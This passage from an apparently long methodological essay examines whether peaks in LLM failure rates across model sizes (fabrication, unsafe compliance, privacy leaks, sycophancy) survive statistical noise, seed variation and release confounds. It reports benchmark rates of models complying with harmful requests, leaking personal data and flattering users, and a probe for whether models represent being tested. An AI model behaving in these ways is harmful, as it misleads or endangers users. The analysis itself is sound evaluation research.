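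The failure rate falls with model size up to 14B and then jumps at 32B, the opposite of a rise and fall. The 32B model did worse than the 14B on all eight combinations and worse than the 1.7B on three of them. A sweep that stopped at 14B would have suggested that the failure rate keeps falling as models get larger.

The jump is also specific to the test. In Roig's results the 14B and 32B models were level, although his trap questions also concern things that don't exist. One obvious difference is that his models had documents to check against, but the prompts and scoring differ too, and nobody has tested these differences separately.

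Jung and Gonen tested only two Llama 3 models, 8B and 70B. The 70B model hallucinated more often on seven of the eight combinations. For example, the rate rose from 26.4% to 50.9% on the meaning of terms, and from 3.7% to 36.2% on the place of named things. Roig also found a rise between these two sizes, so his result probably isn't just a quirk of his documents or scoring program. But Jung and Gonen didn't test the 405B model, so their results don't show whether the rate falls again, and they look like ordinary inverse scaling.

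The 8B model had low rates, but like the smallest of the invented models at the start, it also declined relatively often, even on real and common concepts. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that this may partly explain the good scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

Some families barely change with size, at least in total. OpenAI's gpt-oss models come in 20B and 120B sizes, and in the privacy test that Deniz and colleagues ran, both leaked personal details on 66.9% of prompts. Under an alternative AI judge they were again almost level, at 60.4% and 60.0%. But the identical totals conceal large differences between types of request:

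| Request | gpt-oss 20B leaks | gpt-oss 120B leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Redact the document | 28.1% | 76.0% |
| Summarise the document | 82.2% | 55.5% |
| Reword the document | 97.0% | 85.7% |
| Answer a database-style query | 5.8% | 1.1% |

The larger model is much worse at redaction but better at the other three tasks, and the differences happen to cancel out. A flat line in a size sweep can be as misleading as a hump if the test mixes tasks whose failure rates change in different directions.

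### How common irregular curves are

These cases were easy to notice because they look odd, so they can't tell us how often such curves occur. The best available base rate is the 39% of tasks (18 of 46) on which Lourie and colleagues found predictable improvement. They defined the five categories for the other 28 as follows, restated here as failure rates:

- **Inverse:** the failure rate rises as the models get better at predicting text.
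- **Nonmonotonic:** the failure rate switches between rising and falling.
- **Noisy:** the failure rate falls, but individual models vary greatly around the trend.
- **Trendless:** the failure rate is flat, or there is too much noise to make out a trend.
- **Breakthrough:** the failure rate starts flat, drops abruptly and then levels off.

A rise-and-fall curve would count as nonmonotonic, but so would Qwen3's fall and rise, or a curve that changes direction several times. The share of tasks with a rise-and-fall curve must therefore be smaller than the 61% with irregular scaling. The researchers sorted the curves by eye instead of using formal criteria so that the results wouldn't depend on one formula, and they accept that others might classify some tasks differently.

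It's also a stretch to apply the 39% to released chat models. The horizontal axis in this work is loss on held-out text, not parameter count. Gadre and colleagues trained the models for a research project, at different scales and on several well-known text collections, and tested them with worked examples in the prompt. The tasks were established benchmarks such as BoolQ (yes/no questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending), where the usual failure is a wrong answer, unlike most of the failures in this section. The work is still evidence that irregular curves are not unusual, even on popular tasks and with models from a single project.

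If model size had no bearing on a failure, every ordering of the models would be equally likely. The highest failure rate would then fall on a middle size in one third of families with three sizes, like Llama 3.1, and in half of families with four, like Gemma 3. In families this small, the position of the peak is therefore weak evidence by itself. Whether the hump is real has to be judged by how large the gaps between failure rates are and whether they recur.

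A rise-and-fall curve found in one set of models may not recur in another, even on the same task. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks that two research groups had both used, measuring all the models' losses on the same text. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the models from Gadre and colleagues had a nonmonotonic curve. Models from Magnusson and colleagues, trained partly on the same text collections, had a clean, regular one. The two groups differed in model architecture, prompt wording, number of worked examples and number of answer choices, any of which could explain the different curves. The number of choices is easy to overlook, but a model that guesses at random fails less often when there are fewer of them.

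BoolQ, by contrast, showed no visible trend among the models from Magnusson and colleagues, but a clearer one among those from Gadre and colleagues. In this case, the researchers attribute the difference to the first set of models, which covered too narrow a range of losses for a trend to emerge. The same could easily happen in a sweep of three or four neighbouring sizes.

A change of test setup can create or remove a rise-and-fall curve even when the task has the same name. Roig notes that nobody has repeated his results with a different testing method. Jung and Gonen's 8B and 70B results partly provide such a check for the rise in Llama, but there is no comparable check for the fall at 405B.

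### Where the peaks are and which failures have them

Failure rates peak at different sizes in different model families. Llama 3.1 fabricates most at 70B, and Gemma 3 gives the most unsafe responses at 12B, if the reported 27B figure is right. PaLM's rise-and-fall curves peaked at 8B on some tasks and 62B on others. Qwen3 had its lowest hallucination rate at 14B, close to Gemma 3's 12B peak in unsafe responses. Any parameter-count threshold that made models fail would have to differ for every family and every type of failure.

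In the recent cases, the failures that become more common over part of the size range are mostly failures to hold back: inventing a missing fact, helping with a harmful request, or describing something that doesn't exist. Failures of ability tend to fall with size, as people expected. In Llama 3.1 at 32K tokens, errors in finding and combining facts fell at every step up in size, and so did wrong answers to factual questions in Gemma 3.

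This could just reflect which studies attract attention, and it doesn't fit PaLM, whose rise-and-fall curves mostly came from tasks where the model couldn't decline to answer. Larger models also don't always hold back less. On average, Qwen3 abstained more often with each increase in size up to 14B, and gpt-oss 120B gave unsafe responses to 0.6% of harmful requests, compared with 2.9% for the 20B.

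## Is the peak larger than the noise?

The failure rate falls by 23 points after the peak in Llama 3.1, but by only 1.1 points in Gemma 3. Both appear as peaks on a plot. Before looking for a cause, a researcher should check whether chance alone could easily produce a peak as high as the one observed.

### How often chance produces a peak

If k sizes of a model have the same true failure rate, luck alone decides their measured order. All k! possible orders (k × (k − 1) × … × 1) are then equally likely, and only two are monotone, one rising throughout and one falling throughout.

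To count the orders with a single peak, start with the highest failure rate. Each of the other k − 1 rates can go on its left or its right, which gives 2^(k−1) choices. Once the sides are fixed there is only one way to arrange them, because the rates must rise on the left and fall on the right. Two of these arrangements put all the other rates on one side, which makes the curve monotone. Subtracting them gives

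P(monotone) = 2 / k!

P(single interior peak) = (2^(k−1) − 2) / k!

| Sizes tested | Possible orders | Monotone by chance | Single interior peak by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 24 | 8% | 25% |
| 5 | 120 | 2% | 12% |
| 6 | 720 | 0.3% | 4% |

With three sizes, a peak is as likely as a monotone curve, and the remaining third of orders are valleys. With four, a peak is three times as likely as a monotone curve. (The highest rate falls on a middle size in half of the four-size orders, but half of those curves turn more than once.)

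A clean peak across six sizes is therefore some evidence against luck, while a peak across three is almost none. But this calculation uses only the order of the rates, not the gaps between them. It also assumes that all the sizes have the same true failure rate, which is rarely the most plausible alternative to a real peak. If the true rate falls with size, one unlucky measurement is enough to create a bump.

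### The standard error of a gap

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary between draws. For two failure rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ separate items, the standard error of their difference is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

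By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If there were no true difference, a difference that large would still occur in about 5% of samples.

Take the fall in Gemma 3's unsafe responses from 15.6% at 12B to 14.5% at 27B. With n items per size, the difference reaches 1.96 standard errors when

n = (1.96 / 0.011)² × (0.156 × 0.844 + 0.145 × 0.855) ≈ 8,100.

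The benchmark had 1,768 requests, so the standard error was about 1.2 points and the fall was only 0.9 standard errors. The rise from 8.6% at 4B to 15.6% at 12B was 6.4. (A new study that wanted a good chance of detecting a true 1.1-point fall would need more than 8,100 items.)

The middle size must fail more often than both a smaller size and a larger one, and both gaps must be larger than the noise. On the ten PaLM tasks with failure rates, this rule gives the same labels that Wei and colleagues chose without stating a tolerance. On Negation QA, for instance, the fall from 71.0% to 60.0% is 2.9 standard errors with 300 items. On Into the Unknown, which they labelled inverse, the final fall is 0.4 standard errors.

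### Comparing models on the same items

The formula above usually overestimates the noise in a size sweep, because all the models answer the same questions. Some questions are hard for every model, so an unusually hard set raises all the failure rates together. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by using the difference between two models' results on each question. The numbers in this example are invented.

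| | Large model fails | Large model succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle model fails | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Middle model succeeds | 30 | 670 | 700 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The middle model fails on 30.0% of items and the large one on 27.0%. Call the number of items that only the middle model fails b, and the number that only the large model fails c. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its paired standard error is

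SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

With b = 60, c = 30 and n = 1,000, the paired standard error is 0.94 points, so the 3-point gap is 3.2 standard errors. The unpaired formula assumes that the two models' failures are unrelated, so it gives a standard error of 2.0 points and the gap is only 1.5 standard errors. If the failures were unrelated, the models would both fail on about 81 items and disagree on about 408, and the paired formula would also give 2.0 points.

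Miller recommends pairing wherever possible, since even unrelated models tend to fail the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests, the paired standard error of the gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, which makes it smaller than the unpaired one by a factor of about 1.4. If that holds for Gemma 3, the standard error would drop to about 0.9 points, and the fall would still be only 1.3 standard errors. But that factor is only a typical value, and a precise answer requires the results for each request. Anyone who publishes a size sweep should release these results, because readers can't reconstruct the pairing from the rates.

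### Small tests and related questions

These formulas rely on the normal approximation, which assumes that the error follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations of small tests with known true scores. With 100 items, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true score 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, were also too narrow.

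The approximation is at its worst near 0% and 100%, where the ends of a size sweep often lie. A model that fails on none of 20 items has an estimated standard error of zero, as if its true failure rate were certainly zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. The Wilson interval runs from

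( p + z²/2n − z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

to the same expression with a plus sign before the square root, where z is 1.96. For 0 failures out of 20, it runs from 0% to 16%.

For a paired comparison with few disagreements, a sign test is simple and doesn't need the approximation. It treats each disagreement as equally likely to go either way if neither model is worse. If two models disagree on nine items and the middle size fails on seven of them, a split at least that uneven would occur 18% of the time under this assumption, so it would be poor evidence of a peak.

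Related questions cause a bigger problem, because they can make a large test much less informative than its question count suggests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller uses a clustered standard error, which accounts for how much the scores within each group move together. With real results from Anthropic models, it was 1.34 on DROP, compared with 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent. The 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 unrelated ones. The clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, but only 1.1 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

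The same issue affects the upturn in Qwen3's hallucination rate at 32B. Jung and Gonen asked several questions about each fake term or name, so the eight increases they found are not eight independent confirmations.

### Noise that more items cannot remove

A repeat of the test could differ in more than its questions.

| Source of noise | What changes in a repeat | What reduces the noise |
|---|---|---|
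| Items | The questions | More items |
| Answers | The model's sampled answer to the same question | More attempts per item, or more items |
| Wording and judge | The prompt, or the model that scores the answers | More prompts, or more judges |
| Training seed | The model's weights | More training runs at each size |

In simplified form, the variance (the squared standard error) of a gap between two sizes is

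variance ≈ I/N + A/(N × K) + W/V + T/S.

Here N is the number of items, K the attempts per item, V the number of prompts or judges, and S the number of training runs per size. I, A, W and T measure how much each source contributes. As N grows, the terms for items and answers shrink towards zero, but W/V and T/S stay the same. A very large test with one prompt and one model per size therefore gives a precise measurement of a result that might not recur with another prompt or training run.

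Wang found that in paired comparisons, the noise from sampling answers was typically larger than the noise from the choice of items. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, two models with failure rates near 50% must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many answers per problem as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

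Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get the same answer every time, because doing so changes the behaviour under test. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly varies evenly between one third and 1 across questions, so the failure rate is 33%. At temperature zero the model always picks its more likely answer, and the failure rate drops to 25%. If confidence differs between model sizes, this shift could change the shape of the curve.

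*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much prompt wording and the choice of judge add to the noise in scores. In a safety test with 141 responses and three AI judges, the terms involving the judge accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score, while prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. Across this test and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, the terms involving the prompt together accounted for only 2.7%.

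These figures describe the error in an average score, so they may overstate the error in the gap between two sizes. A judge that is equally strict with every size raises the whole curve without changing its shape. But the judge can distort the shape if it treats the sizes differently, for example by accepting a disclaimer that only the larger models write.

### Training seeds

A training seed usually sets a model's random initial weights and the order of its training data, so two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different models. Asking more questions doesn't reduce this noise. A million questions would measure a released 7B model's failure rate almost perfectly, but they couldn't show how another 7B model trained with the same recipe and a different seed would have done.

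Someone choosing among released models can ignore this, but anyone who says that size causes the peak is generalizing about 7B models from a single one.

The most direct evidence on how much seeds matter comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters. Average accuracy was mostly stable, and larger models did better on every task that wasn't too hard for all of them. However, two of the ten runs at 410M were outliers with spikes in their training loss, so a developer who trained only one 410M model with this recipe would have had a one-in-five chance of releasing an outlier. Runs of the same size also agreed only moderately on individual answers, even when their overall scores were close.

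Results for larger models are mixed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three runs of a 3B model, a spread of 0.5 points, but the same runs spanned 1.6 points on a single grammar test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy varied greatly among 1.3B models, even when the order of the training data was fixed. Averages over many tasks are apparently steadier than scores on single tests, and a rise-and-fall curve usually comes from a single test.

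Fine-tuning also adds noise. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between fine-tuning runs that differed only in seed was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-item benchmark. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compared three fine-tuning seeds per model and found that cognitive bias scores varied somewhat more than MMLU scores. Failures such as fabrication or unsafe compliance depend heavily on fine-tuning, so they call for extra caution.

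*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) compares amounts of fine-tuning data rather than model sizes. With one seed, going from 2,000 to 2,348 training examples produced a difference whose 95% interval excluded zero. The effect disappeared with new seeds, and the best amount of data differed from seed to seed.

Seeds can also produce a peak when results at one size fall into separate clusters rather than a bell curve. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on counting and addition with hundreds of seeds at each size. At many sizes the runs split into two clusters, one that had learned to handle longer problems and one that hadn't. They found similar clusters in Qwen2.5-0.5B when they randomly reset its last layers 80 times, retraining the model after each reset. Models in one cluster failed on almost every MMLU question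 because they couldn't follow the answer format, while those in the other did at least as well as random guessing. The 1.5B models, retrained on the same data, all did about as well as guessing or better.

Suppose small, middle and large models learn a skill in 50%, 70% and 90% of training runs. Larger models are more reliable, so the underlying trend has no peak. But if a developer trains one model of each size, the chance that only the middle one fails to learn the skill is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 13.5%. The resulting peak could be very large, and adding test items would not remove it. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because the starting weights it generates for different sizes are not meaningfully related.

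### A bump at 7B in Qwen2.5-Coder

*DELULU*, a benchmark of made-up code, brings most of these issues together. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) gave models real source files with a short gap and asked them to fill it. A completion passes if the finished file compiles and runs without errors. Converted from pass rates, the failure rates for the Qwen2.5-Coder family are:

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
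|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 56.4% | 35.3% | 23.3% | 28.9% | 18.5% | 15.5% |

Over the whole range, the failure rate falls as model size increases, except for a bump at 7B. A researcher who had tested only the 3B, 7B and 14B models would have seen a clear rise and fall.

The benchmark has 1,951 samples, but many share the same file and gap, and a model gives the same answer to each of these. The pass rates therefore cover only the 950 unique contexts. With n = 950, the difference between 3B and 7B is 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0, or 2.8 standard errors. Using n = 1,951 would wrongly raise this to 4.0 standard errors. A bump could start at any of the five neighbouring pairs among the six sizes, but the difference is still significant after correcting for five comparisons (p ≈ 0.03).

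Pairing the models would probably shrink the standard error, but accounting for clustering would increase it. The contexts come from at most 319 code repositories, so some of them are related. If clustering made the standard error 1.4 times larger, the gap would fall to about 1.96 standard errors. The per-item results would show which adjustment matters more.

The training seed is the larger source of uncertainty, since only one model was released at each size. If the failure rates of models that differed only in seed typically varied by 1.4 points, that alone would also bring the gap down to 1.96 standard errors. The 1.6-point range on the grammar test makes that much variation plausible, though far from certain.

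Erfanian and colleagues decline to name a cause, saying that would take several seeds, a study of the models' layers and details of the training recipe. But their description of the inversion as consistent across all four metrics is too strong. The 7B did worse than the 3B on exact matches and on similarity to the correct text, but the two tied on CodeBLEU, a measure of code similarity. The 7B also produced fewer completions that were closer to the planted hallucination than to the correct code (1.1%, compared with 1.7% for the 3B). Even if the 7B had done worse on all four metrics, these wouldn't count as separate replications, because they were all calculated from the same outputs.

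The mixed metrics fit the paper's observation that the 7B tends to keep writing after it should have stopped. The researchers cut off the 0.5B's output at the length of the correct answer to prevent this sort of error, but they did not do this for the larger Qwen models. Applying the same limit to every size would show how much of the bump comes from failing to stop.

### When the measurement makes the shape

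A peak can be highly significant and recur with new items but still come from how the researcher scored the models' outputs.

A shared threshold can cause this. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) showed models multiple-choice questions along with six fabricated "peers" who all gave the same wrong answer. A rule kept every answer option to which the model gave enough probability, and a question counted as a failure if the rule dropped the correct option. They set the threshold so that about 10% of questions would fail without peers.

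| Qwen2.5 under pressure from peers | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule drops the correct option, shared threshold | 4.0% | 54.8% | 51.9% |
| Model changes its answer | 32.8% | 31.3% | 53.7% |

With one threshold for all sizes, the failure rate rose by 51 points from 1.5B to 3B and then fell slightly, even though the 1.5B and 3B models changed their answers about equally often. When each size had its own threshold, the 51-point spread shrank to 8 points. Hu and Su think the sizes probably differ in how they distribute their confidence. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one option leaves the others below a common threshold, while a model that spreads its probability more evenly might keep the correct option above the threshold even after its answer changes.

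Using the same threshold for every model size is reasonable if users would do so too. Otherwise, the researcher should also plot the underlying scores, or set a threshold for each size on separate data. The same problem can arise in any test that converts a score into pass or fail, including one where a model declines to answer when its confidence is low.

The prompt can distort results even more. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined a method for detecting whether a model internally represents that it is being tested. The method compares the model's internal activity on prompts that announce a test with its activity on ordinary prompts, then scores how well the difference separates new examples. Noël varied only the words around the task text, using 36 combinations of test and non-test wording on four Qwen2.5 sizes from 0.5B to 7B.

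The correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 with one wrapper, −0.02 with another and −0.82 with a third. The wrapper with almost no trend had a peak at 3B. In total, 21 wrappers gave a positive trend and 15 a negative one. These trends were not item noise, because each wrapper gave a similar slope when Noël recalculated it on separate halves of the items. A comparison using one wrapper had a reliability of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited items would raise that only to 0.021, but unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.541.

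This case is extreme because the score describes internal activity instead of answers, and because Noël deliberately chose a wide range of wrappers. Messing's MMLU result suggests that ordinary multiple-choice tests are much less sensitive to wording. But nobody can tell in advance how sensitive their test is, and rerunning a sweep with a few different prompts takes little work compared with searching for the cause of a peak that only one prompt produces.

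### Scanning many tasks for a peak

People often notice a peak after looking through many tasks, so chance is a more likely explanation than the standard errors suggest. If the true failure rate on each task is the same for all three sizes, the middle size will still have the highest measured rate on about a third of the tasks, or about seven out of 20.

Requiring a peak to be statistically significant makes false peaks less common but doesn't eliminate them. For three equally good models with independent errors, the chance that the middle one's failure rate exceeds both neighbours' by at least 1.96 standard errors is about 0.5% on any one task. Over 100 unrelated tasks, the chance of at least one such peak is about 37%. Each additional category, language, metric, denominator or prompt a researcher tries adds to the number of curves examined, even if the paper shows only one.

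A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of tasks. With 100 tasks, each of the two gaps would have to be at least about 3.5 standard errors. A better check is to retest the chosen task with new items. The peak will often be lower the second time, because a task that stands out in a large scan usually does so partly by chance.

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, faced the same problem when they looked for individual questions on which larger versions of BERT, an early language model, did worse than smaller ones. Comparing one model of each size, they found that BERT-Large was wrong and BERT-Base right on 4.5% of questions. But two BERT-Base models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed gave different answers on about 8%, so most of that 4.5% could have been noise.

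They therefore trained 50 versions at each size, using ten pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds each. To estimate how many declines chance would produce, they mixed models of the two sizes into groups with equal numbers of each and compared the groups. After subtracting these chance declines, they found evidence of a true decline on at least 1.2% of questions.

Someone scanning a released family can borrow part of this method. For each question, they can randomly shuffle which size gave which result, redraw all the curves and count the peaks. Repeating this many times shows how many peaks to expect if size made no difference to any question. The shuffle can't account for variation between training seeds, because measuring that would require more than one model of each size.

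## Do the sizes differ in training or release version?

A peak that recurs with new items and new prompts probably reflects a real difference between the released models. But the developer may have trained those models differently, since one family name can cover several training recipes and releases. In that case, size could have little to do with the peak.

Model names can be ambiguous even in a developer's own documentation. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists Llama 3 models from April 2024 and Llama 3.1 models from July 2024. All its results are for the 3.1 models, but Meta calls these "Llama 3" for short. Someone who copied those results into a sweep of the April models would mix two releases without knowing it.

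### One row per model

Before looking for an explanation of a peak, write a table with one row per model and these columns:

- the exact release, with any version number or date code
- the release date
- the number of pretraining tokens
- pruning (making a model by removing weights from a larger one) or distillation (training it on a larger model's outputs), and which larger model the developer used
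- the fine-tuning stages
- the design, either mixture-of-experts or dense (every weight works on every token)
- the reasoning mode, meaning whether the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and whether the test left this on
- the chat template, the markers that software puts around each turn of a conversation

The next step is to mark every column that changes with size and note between which sizes it changes. If a column changes where the failure rate turns, that change is a rival explanation for the turn. Where the documentation gives no value, the entry should be "unknown", not the value for a neighbouring size.

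Some settings should change with size, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Larger models usually need smaller steps. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) lists Meta's peak learning rate as 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the 8B model, 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the 70B and 8 × 10⁻⁵ for the 405B. Using the same rate for all three would have made the comparison less fair, because it would have suited some sizes better than others.

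### Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3

The table below draws on Meta's report, Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Models with identical entries share a row.

| Model | Date | Pretraining tokens | Fine-tuning | Design | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 70B | July 2024 | about 15T | examples and preference comparisons, with help from the 405B | dense | 128K |
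| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6T | examples and preference comparisons | dense | 128K |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B | 2025 | 36T | distillation from the 32B or 235B | dense | 32K |
| Qwen3 4B, 8B, 14B | 2025 | 36T | distillation from the 32B or 235B | dense | 128K |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 2025 | 36T | distillation from the 32B or 235B | mixture-of-experts | 128K |
| Qwen3 32B | 2025 | 36T | full four-stage process | dense | 128K |
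| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 2025 | 36T | full four-stage process | mixture-of-experts | 128K |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2025 | 2T | distillation, then reinforcement learning | dense | 32K |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2025 | 4T | distillation, then reinforcement learning | dense | 128K |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2025 | 12T | distillation, then reinforcement learning | dense | 128K |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 14T | distillation, then reinforcement learning | dense | 128K |

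Llama 3.1 has the most uniform recipe of the three, although Meta used the 405B to improve the two smaller models. The same training step can also have different effects at different sizes. Meta tried finishing pretraining on a small amount of high-quality code and mathematics. This improved the 8B's results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 24%, but the gain for the 405B was negligible.

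Llama 3.2 and 3.3 came out after Meta's report and need their own rows, filled in from their model cards. Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B differently from the 3.1 models, using token probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B during pretraining, as *AdditiveLLM* (2025) describes.

In Qwen3, every size saw the same amount of text, so token count can't explain any difference between sizes. The fine-tuning changes between 14B and 32B. Alibaba put the 32B and 235B through four stages:

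1. worked examples of long reasoning
2. reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers
3. training to switch reasoning on and off
4. reinforcement learning on more than 20 general tasks

Alibaba did not use this process for the smaller models. It first trained them on answers from the 32B or 235B model, then had them generate their own answers and adjusted their token probabilities to match the larger model's. This took a tenth as many GPU hours.

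In Jung and Gonen's test of invented terms and names, the hallucination rate jumped from 7.0% at 14B to 18.3% at 32B. Because the training recipe also changes between these two sizes, the jump is poor evidence about the effect of size. But the recipe can't be the whole explanation, because the same two models had similar rates in Roig's test. Alibaba's fourth training stage included rewards for not hallucinating when the model answers from retrieved documents. Roig's test supplies documents and Jung and Gonen's doesn't, which could explain why the 32B did well on the first and badly on the second. However, the smaller models may have learned the same behavior from their teacher models, and nobody has tested this explanation.

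Gemma 3 has the opposite problem, because Google distilled every size but trained the larger models on far more text. The next table compares the token counts with the unsafe response rates that Deniz and colleagues found.

| Gemma 3 | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 2T | 4T | 12T | 14T |
| Tokens per parameter | 2,000 | 1,030 | 1,020 | 520 |
| Unsafe responses | 6.2% | 8.6% | 15.6% | 14.5% |

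From 4B to 12B, the number of training tokens tripled and the unsafe rate nearly doubled, while from 12B to 27B the number of tokens rose by only a sixth and the unsafe rate barely changed. The unsafe rate follows training tokens more closely than model size, though four models are too few to separate the two effects. The 4B model also has image input and a longer context window, unlike the 1B model.

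Distilling every size in a family from one large teacher may help some sizes more than others. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that larger teachers did not always produce better students. In one comparison, with 300 billion training tokens, a student did better on downstream tasks with a 3.8B teacher than with an 8.0B teacher.

The reasoning mode and chat template are the same across sizes within each family, but a tester can still introduce a difference. Qwen3 models reason before answering unless the tester turns this off, so a sweep that combines results from two test setups may compare a reasoning 8B with a non-reasoning 14B. Text given to Gemma 3 models must start with a special marker, which the tester's software has to insert as a token because typing its name doesn't work.

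The Pythia models, which Michaelov and Bergen tested, were built for studying how models change with training and scale, as *Pythia* (2023) explains. Every size was trained on the same number of tokens from one collection of text, which *Hidden Holes* (2024) identifies as the Pile. A curve across Pythia sizes is therefore much better evidence about the effect of size than a curve across Gemma 3 sizes. But the Pythia models are small and have no chat fine-tuning, so they can't show how size affects failures that depend on fine-tuning, such as complying with harmful requests.

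### Redrawing the Llama curve with other releases

Roig's results include models from other releases, so we can replot the Llama 3.1 peak with them. These are the lowest fabrication rates at 32K tokens, as a share of trap questions.

| Models in the sweep | 1B | 3B | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release 3.1 only | | | 39.98% | 49.50% | 26.51% |
| 3.1, with the 3.3 model at 70B | | | 39.98% | 41.67% | 26.51% |
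| 3.1, with 3.2 models at 1B and 3B | 47.35% | 42.29% | 39.98% | 49.50% | 26.51% |
| 3.2 at 1B and 3B, 3.3 at 70B, 3.1 elsewhere | 47.35% | 42.29% | 39.98% | 41.67% | 26.51% |

Replacing the 70B with its 3.3 successor shrinks the rise in failure rate from 9.5 points to 1.7. That is less than the 2.38-point difference Roig found between runs of Qwen3 235B on two servers with the same hardware (24.01% and 21.63%), so it could easily be noise. Adding the 3.2 models to the original curve makes it fall, rise and fall again. With both changes, the 1B has the highest failure rate, and the rate falls almost throughout as size increases.

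The rise and fall at 32K therefore disappears when the release changes. At 128K tokens the peak remains, since the 3.3 model's rate is 53.89%, only slightly below the 3.1 model's 56.67%. Adding the 3.2 models produces a second peak, because the 3B has a fabrication rate of 56.74% and the 1B has a rate of 28.33%. The 1B's low rate is not very informative, because the model gets so little right at either length.

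The sweep with only release 3.1 is still the cleanest of these, since mixing releases adds a confound. But the two 70B models differ by 7.8 points at 32K despite being the same size, so most of the 9.5-point rise could come from how Meta trained the 3.1 version. The 3.3 model isn't better on every measure, since its error rate on facts found in one document is 19.5%, compared with 10.1% for the 3.1 model, with each at its best overall setting. It may decline more readily in general, but these error rates count declined and wrong answers together, so they can't confirm this.

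The effect is even larger in Qwen3. The original 4B fabricated on 57.44% of trap questions and the later 4B-2507 on 25.30%. That 32-point gap is almost as large as the gap between the original 4B and 32B. If a researcher used the 2507 model at 4B, the Qwen3 curve would start at 25.30% and rise to a small peak of 27.48% at 8B, instead of falling from the start.

The effect also appears on tests that don't measure fabrication. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives accuracies that convert to failure rates of 58.3% for the original 4B, 60.7% for the original 8B and 38.0% for the 4B-2507.

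Labels need checking as well. Roig gives the same 36.11% fabrication rate for "Qwen3 30B-A3B" in one table and "Qwen3 30B-A3B 2507" in another. A reader would have to find out which release he tested before plotting it with the original Qwen3 models.

### A size effect that reversed between generations

In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of honesty, in eight of Google's Gemini models. He used 350 prompts with three sets of system instructions, and an AI judge scored each response from 1 (none) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement with a false or harmful premise). The figures below are average scores, not failure rates.

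| Average sycophancy score | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, all prompts and instructions | 1.71 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 3.0, all prompts and instructions | 1.53 | 1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5, demands for praise, no added instructions | 3.66 | 4.15 |
| Gemini 3.0, demands for praise, no added instructions | 2.64 | 3.19 and 3.29 |

In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than Flash, but in 3.0 it was slightly less so. Someone who had tested only generation 2.5 might have concluded that sycophancy grows with size. Keough doesn't claim a mechanism for the 2.5 result. He suggests a change in Google's training methods as one possible reason for the reversal, but he can't confirm it.

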